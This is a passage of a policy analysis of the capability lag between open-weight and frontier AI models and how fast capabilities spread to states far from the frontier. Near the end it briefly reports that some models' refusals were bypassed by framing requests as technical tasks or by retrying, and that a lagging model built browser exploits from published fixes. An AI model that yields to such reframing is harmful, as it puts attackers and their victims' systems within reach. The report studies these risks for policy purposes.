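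Moonshot's Kimi K3 intensified the argument over the lag in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the first open model to exceed GPT-4's estimated size. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which results to publish, so these results alone are limited evidence about the lag.

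Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the improvement was real. He called K3 a true frontier model and thought the lag had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He noted that K3 ranked second overall with Vals AI, an outside evaluator. He attributed R1's success to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies, and K3's to steady work on data, methods, tools and scale. If he is right, K3's high scores reflect a generally better model and not just practice on the tests.

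The two governments' institutes tested K3's hacking ability a week after it was announced, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). This doesn't refute Lambert's estimate, which was about general ability, and the leading American models had become much better at hacking only that spring. But it does show that a model close to the frontier on most published tests can be far behind on one that governments care about.

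A test on everyday work gives the sceptics some support. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, with one attempt each and no human help. No model was reliable enough to replace an employee. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those. Eleven tasks at one organisation is a small sample, but developers could not have trained their models for these tasks.

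The true lag for general ability is probably longer than the lag measured on public tests. Given the biases in the private tests, eight to ten months is a reasonable upper estimate, still much shorter than the sixteen-month lag for GPT-4.

### Measurements from autumn 2026

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a line to the lag on one popular index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, did not take this seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka published a new measurement on 3 December, using a related index. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November,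 the shortest lag Raschka lists.

The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. Amazon was therefore about three months behind Moonshot in open models, despite its wealth and unrestricted access to chips. This gap partly reflects priorities, since American companies with stronger models mostly keep them closed.

The lag was longer in a less familiar area, visual and spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September open models were about seven months behind on a test that uses 60 photographs of furniture at different stages of assembly. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so the lag covered most of the period of improvement.

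The studies disagree about whether the lag since 2024 has halved with each era, stayed flat at five months, or grown following R1's release. Their estimates of the lag's length overlap much more.

| Capability | Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 level | ECI and most other tests, Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 months |
| Reasoning | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, R1 (Raschka) | January 2025 | 4 months |
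| Reasoning | combined score, updated R1 against o1 (Cloutier and colleagues) | May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agent work | combined score, Kimi K2.6 against Opus 4.5 (Cloutier and colleagues) | April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agent work | combined score, GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.2 (Cloutier and colleagues) | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Agent work | METR task length (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General ability | ECI, average over levels (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
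| General ability | ECI, average over days (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| General ability | nine public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| General ability | eight private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| General ability | average of 18 benchmarks (Dborin) | June 2026 | just under 5 months |
| General ability | combined score, GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | July 2026 | 6 months |
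| General ability | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months, or 2 at release |
| Cyber | short tasks and simulated networks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | combined score, GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber | cybersecurity version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | furniture assembly test (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 months |

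## When later capabilities would reach states far from the frontier

A state that cannot train a frontier model can get a new capability within months by downloading another developer's model, or within years by training its own. If open-weight developers keep publishing their best work, a comparable model will probably be available to download about eight months after the closed model's release, with a plausible range of three to fifteen months. A state that can train with 1e24 FLOP, about what DeepSeek-V2 took, would need nearly three years to match a model trained with GPT-4's compute, and perhaps twice as long to match one of the largest models of 2025.

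### The argument premise by premise

The case for rapid diffusion to distant states has four premises:

1. A leading laboratory develops a new capability.
2. An open-weight developer matches it some months later.
3. That developer publishes the weights.
4. A distant state downloads the weights, runs them and adapts them to its own purposes.

The GPT-4 episode strongly supports the claim that open-weight developers catch up. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral all caught up with GPT-4 within 14 to 16 months, so the outcome didn't depend on one company's luck. Open-weight developers have usually taken less time to match later capabilities.

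The episode is weaker evidence that developers will keep releasing model weights. All four companies released theirs in 2024, but few people thought a GPT-4-level chatbot was very dangerous. A company that gives away such a model might still hesitate to release one that can break into computer networks.

Any state with an internet connection could easily download the model files. The evidence that states far from the frontier then adapted them is uneven. Russia's T-Bank certainly adapted them, Iran may have done so for its national platform, and there is no known North Korean case.

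The first premise also leaves out a delay. Outsiders learn of a capability only when the laboratory reveals it, which took seven months for GPT-4. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached today's public scores earlier with private models.

### Adding up the download route

The table covers the period from the day a closed model becomes public until a distant state has an equally capable model adapted to its needs. All figures are in months.

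| Step | Short case | Middle case | Long case |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight developer matches the closed model | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The developer holds back the weights | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The state sets up and adapts the model | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 15.5 |

The first row covers the range of lags measured in 2026. The second row uses half a month because Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, planned to withhold GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

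The last step has the least evidence behind it. CAISI, the American testing centre, downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own cloud servers and completed an assessment about a month after the release. But it had some of Nvidia's best chips and did not adapt the model. T-Bank published its version of Qwen2.5 about three months after Alibaba released the original. Iran presented its prototype five months after starting work, though outsiders don't know which models it used. North Korea might need longer than any of them, or might use a model unmodified and need almost no time.

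The extremes are unlikely to coincide, so most cases should fall well inside the range of 3 to 15 months. A jump as large as GPT-4's could take longer. If the first row used GPT-4's 16 months, the long case would be more than 21 months. T-Bank's T-pro-it-1.0, adapted from Qwen2.5, appeared 21 months after GPT-4.

Running the best downloadable models has also become harder. Llama 3.1 405B needs two standard servers, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs nine at two bytes per parameter and would need three at four bits. Most governments could obtain three servers, but they would need many more to serve thousands of officials or run hundreds of agents at once.

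### Building at home

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, a developer's wait is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of 3. For a state that can train with 1e24 FLOP, the waits for GPT-4 (2.1e25 FLOP) and for a model of 5e26 FLOP are

ln(21) / ln(3) ≈ 2.8 years

ln(500) / ln(3) ≈ 5.7 years

The state would have matched GPT-4 around the end of 2025. It would match Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, in early 2031, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of that model's training compute. With ten times as much compute, the state would match either model 2.1 years sooner.

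The rate of three is only an illustration. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute language models need to reach the same performance halves every 8.4 months, with an interval of 5.3 to 13 months. It also cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for a thousandfold fall in training cost over five years. The second figure includes the falling price of chips, so it suits a state that has a fixed budget and can buy chips freely.

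| Assumption | Yearly gain | Wait for 2.1e25 FLOP | Wait for 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 13 months | 1.9 | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |
| Halves every 8.4 months | 2.7 | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Illustration | 3 | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
| Cost falls 1,000-fold in five years | 4.0 | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| Halves every 5.3 months | 4.8 | 1.9 years | 4.0 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training | 10 | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

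The formula also makes assumptions that changing the rate cannot correct. Heim and Pilz state two of them for their own model of diffusion, that every developer benefits equally from better methods and that each developer's spending stays constant. A sanctioned state with few experienced engineers would probably benefit less. It could, however, save compute by training on the answers of downloaded models, though this would make it less independent.

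The formula also leaves out experiments. Rethink Priorities estimates that experiments and failed attempts brought the total cost of GPT-3's compute to about four times that of the final run. If the state's 1e24 FLOP had to cover experiments and failed attempts in the same proportion, the state would wait another year and three months.

The spread of GPT-4-level AI allows two rough checks of the formula. DeepSeek-V2 used about 1e24 FLOP and roughly matched GPT-4 after 14 months, less than half the 33 months the formula predicts. Sber did not publish the compute for GigaChat 2 MAX, but if it used as much as for its later GigaChat 3 (3.0e24 FLOP), the formula predicts 21 months, and the actual lag was 24. A rate of three therefore seems too low for one of the best Chinese teams and about right for a Russian one, though one uncertain case is too little to generalize from.

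The Grok 4 estimate is the more doubtful of the two, because a model trained with a lot of compute may not have needed that much to reach its capabilities. Less than seven months after Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the ECI (148.2 to 147.4). Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8e24 FLOP to train, about a ninetieth as much as Grok 4. If the formula starts from Kimi K2.5 instead, a state with 1e24 FLOP would reach this level 1.6 years later, around September 2027. That is more than three years earlier than the estimate based on Grok 4's compute. The 5.7-year estimate is better read as the wait for a capability that really requires 5e26 FLOP when it first appears.

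### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

If developers stopped releasing downloadable models, a state that depends on downloads would keep the models it had but would get no better ones. Two of the companies that had made GPT-4-level models downloadable have since kept new models closed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, released on 31 March 2026, and Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, as available only through their developers' services.

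Neither decision delayed downloaders much. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, and it scored 151.6 on the ECI, above Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1 and 3.5 points below Muse Spark. When one company stops publishing its models, downloaders lose little as long as others of similar ability continue.

If five developers could match a new capability and each independently had an even chance of publishing its model, the chance that at least one would publish would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. This makes the lack of common rules important. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed frontier models, but it doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

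But the decisions aren't really independent. Most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and a single order from Beijing could apply to all of them. China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that papers or open-source releases have already made public, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption protects files that are already online, but a new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so even a simplified licence could give officials a chance to block a release. The draft favours openness for now, but it would also make a change of policy easier to carry out.

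Commercial pressure could have the same effect. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times that revenue. Releasing weights for free helps a company win users, but investors at that price will eventually expect it to charge for its best models.

GLM-5.3 was the first serious test of whether a developer would publish a model it considered dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. During the two-week delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model for Z.ai. Z.ai then published the weights despite a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models with such skills would "significantly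 accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to discount his warning, though it could still be right.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of selling it openly. This prevents rivals from training on the model's answers, but they can still develop the same abilities themselves. Nathan Lambert argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level. If so, the restriction limited access to that level of ability for less than five months, from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April to the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, however, no open model had matched Mythos Preview after six months.

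Strong general models will probably remain downloadable in the near future, because several companies published one in the second half of 2026. It is less certain that companies will publish the most capable hacking models. One company published GLM-5.3 despite its own concerns, but the next company, or its government, might decide not to publish.

### Stealing the weights

Theft would remove most of the delay. A state that stole a laboratory's weights would not have to wait for a rival to match the model, or even for the laboratory to release it. A thief could have had GPT-4 seven months before its public release.

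Kimi K3's weights fill 5,600 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about half a day. A laboratory can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. At a hundredth of that speed, copying the same files would take more than seven weeks, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing.

Little is publicly known about how often states have tried to steal model weights or whether any has succeeded. A laboratory might not detect a theft, or might not announce it. The best-known loss of weights, the 2023 leak of Meta's first Llama models, happened after Meta had shared the files with researchers. That leak shows how fast copies spread, but not how hard it is to break into a laboratory.

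Better hacking models may make such break-ins easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that, in every completed run, compromised a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. But the models were closed, and AISI had switched off their safeguards for the test. A state far from the frontier would usually attack with a weaker model than the laboratory could use to defend itself.

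A thief also gets no papers, technical support or later versions, and needs hardware to run a model designed for somebody else's data centre. Getting that hardware would be hard for North Korea and less so for China. Other states could still benefit from a Chinese theft if the thief published the weights or used them to train an open model. An average delay for theft would mean little, because theft might bring a capability to a state far from the frontier before the public has heard of it, or might never do so.

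### What the interval is worth

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She co-wrote the 2023 article that put China "years, not months" behind, but here she assumes that capabilities spread quickly and asks what governments should do during the buffer.

Toner's argument starts from the falling cost of any fixed level of AI ability. A government can oversee the most capable models of the day by watching a few companies with huge computing clusters, but to keep one particular ability from everyone, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. She concludes that permanent restriction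 would be ineffective and oppressive.

Toner would use the interval to strengthen defences. For hacking, her suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best available models into defensive software. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broader vaccines. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers the lists as sketches. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case, arguing that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

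Eight months is enough for only part of such a programme. A software company can fix many flaws in that time and a hospital can buy masks, but nobody can count on developing a universal flu vaccine. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. She also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly improves models already in circulation. A state could then gain a new capability from files it had downloaded a year earlier, leaving no buffer.

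Toner therefore supports limited delays in release and better forecasts of coming capabilities, so that governments can start preparing sooner. Z.ai delayed a release by two weeks, but this added only about a tenth to a five-month lag. Toner also thinks export controls can realistically limit who builds the largest clusters, though they can't stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement. By the estimates above, chip controls can add to the years a state needs to build a frontier model but have little effect on the months before it can download one.

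Restricting access to the leading model can help if defenders get it first. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that this gives them time to fix software flaws before attackers have the same ability. But current models are better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Developers have to test every patch, and a bad one can do serious damage, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024.

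Others expect states far from the frontier to remain marginal however quickly old capabilities reach them. By the time such a state has adapted an open model, the leaders have a stronger one that they can use for defence, and they can run far more copies. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so a state that can't buy many chips falls further behind in computing power even while its models improve.

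A lead of a few months can also matter a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, available by July 2026, failed AISI's Zero Energy test in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra passed it in every completed run. A state that relies on downloaded models would repeatedly face opponents with that kind of advantage.

This argument is convincing for direct contests, such as spying on a well-defended government, where the stronger side tends to win. It is less convincing when an attacker can choose the weakest victim, or when defence is much harder than attack. Heim and Pilz name biotechnology as a field where even a better model may not protect against a worse one.

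An experiment on the web browser Firefox shows how defenders can lose the benefit of a lead. Firefox's developers publish fixes for security flaws before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open model several months behind the frontier, which used them to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The defenders had found the flaws first, but publishing the fixes revealed them to the attacker. A model behind the frontier was good enough because it only had to build the attacks before more than 200 million users updated their browsers.

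### From a benchmark score to a usable capability

GPT-4's spread can't show whether downloaded models make a distant state more dangerous, because GPT-4 could manage only short tasks and could do little harm by itself. Later models with similar scores on well-known tests can differ greatly in the abilities that worry governments, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
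|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking exercises) | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview are practically tied in mathematics and science, partly because both score close to the maximum. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scores more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. Anyone who used GPQA Diamond to date the spread of hacking ability would conclude that GLM-5.2 had caught up in June 2026, when it was still far behind.

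Good scores don't guarantee that a model is useful in practice. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite its fame in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration, but early reasoning models were weak at long tasks. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. A state that downloaded the best open model in 2026 therefore got much more practical help than one that did so in early 2025, even though the best open model was a few months behind the frontier both times.

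Safeguards would hardly hold back a state far from the frontier. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an attack when the request was framed as a technical task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks in AISI's tests, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again. Anyone with a model's weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

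Low prices help an attacker too. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro for the same money, though prices on other hosts may differ. The extra attempts are valuable for scanning thousands of poorly protected systems, but they help less in a long attack on one network if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

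The model's attacks on Firefox let a website copy files from any visitor's computer, but the attacker would still have to set up the site and lure the right people to it. An intelligence service with experienced hackers can do both itself, so it may gain more from an imperfect model than a beginner would.

There is less evidence on biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. Even with correct answers, a state would still need the laboratory, materials and practical skill to make a weapon.

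Events since GLM-5.3's release have so far been milder than some predicted. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. In October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert found little public evidence that much had changed. He became less sure after a wave of serious software flaws came to light later that month, though he didn't trace them to open models. He still expected an expensive period of repairs rather than a collapse of public infrastructure. Two months is a short trial, and it reveals least about governments, which would try to hide any espionage with a downloaded model.
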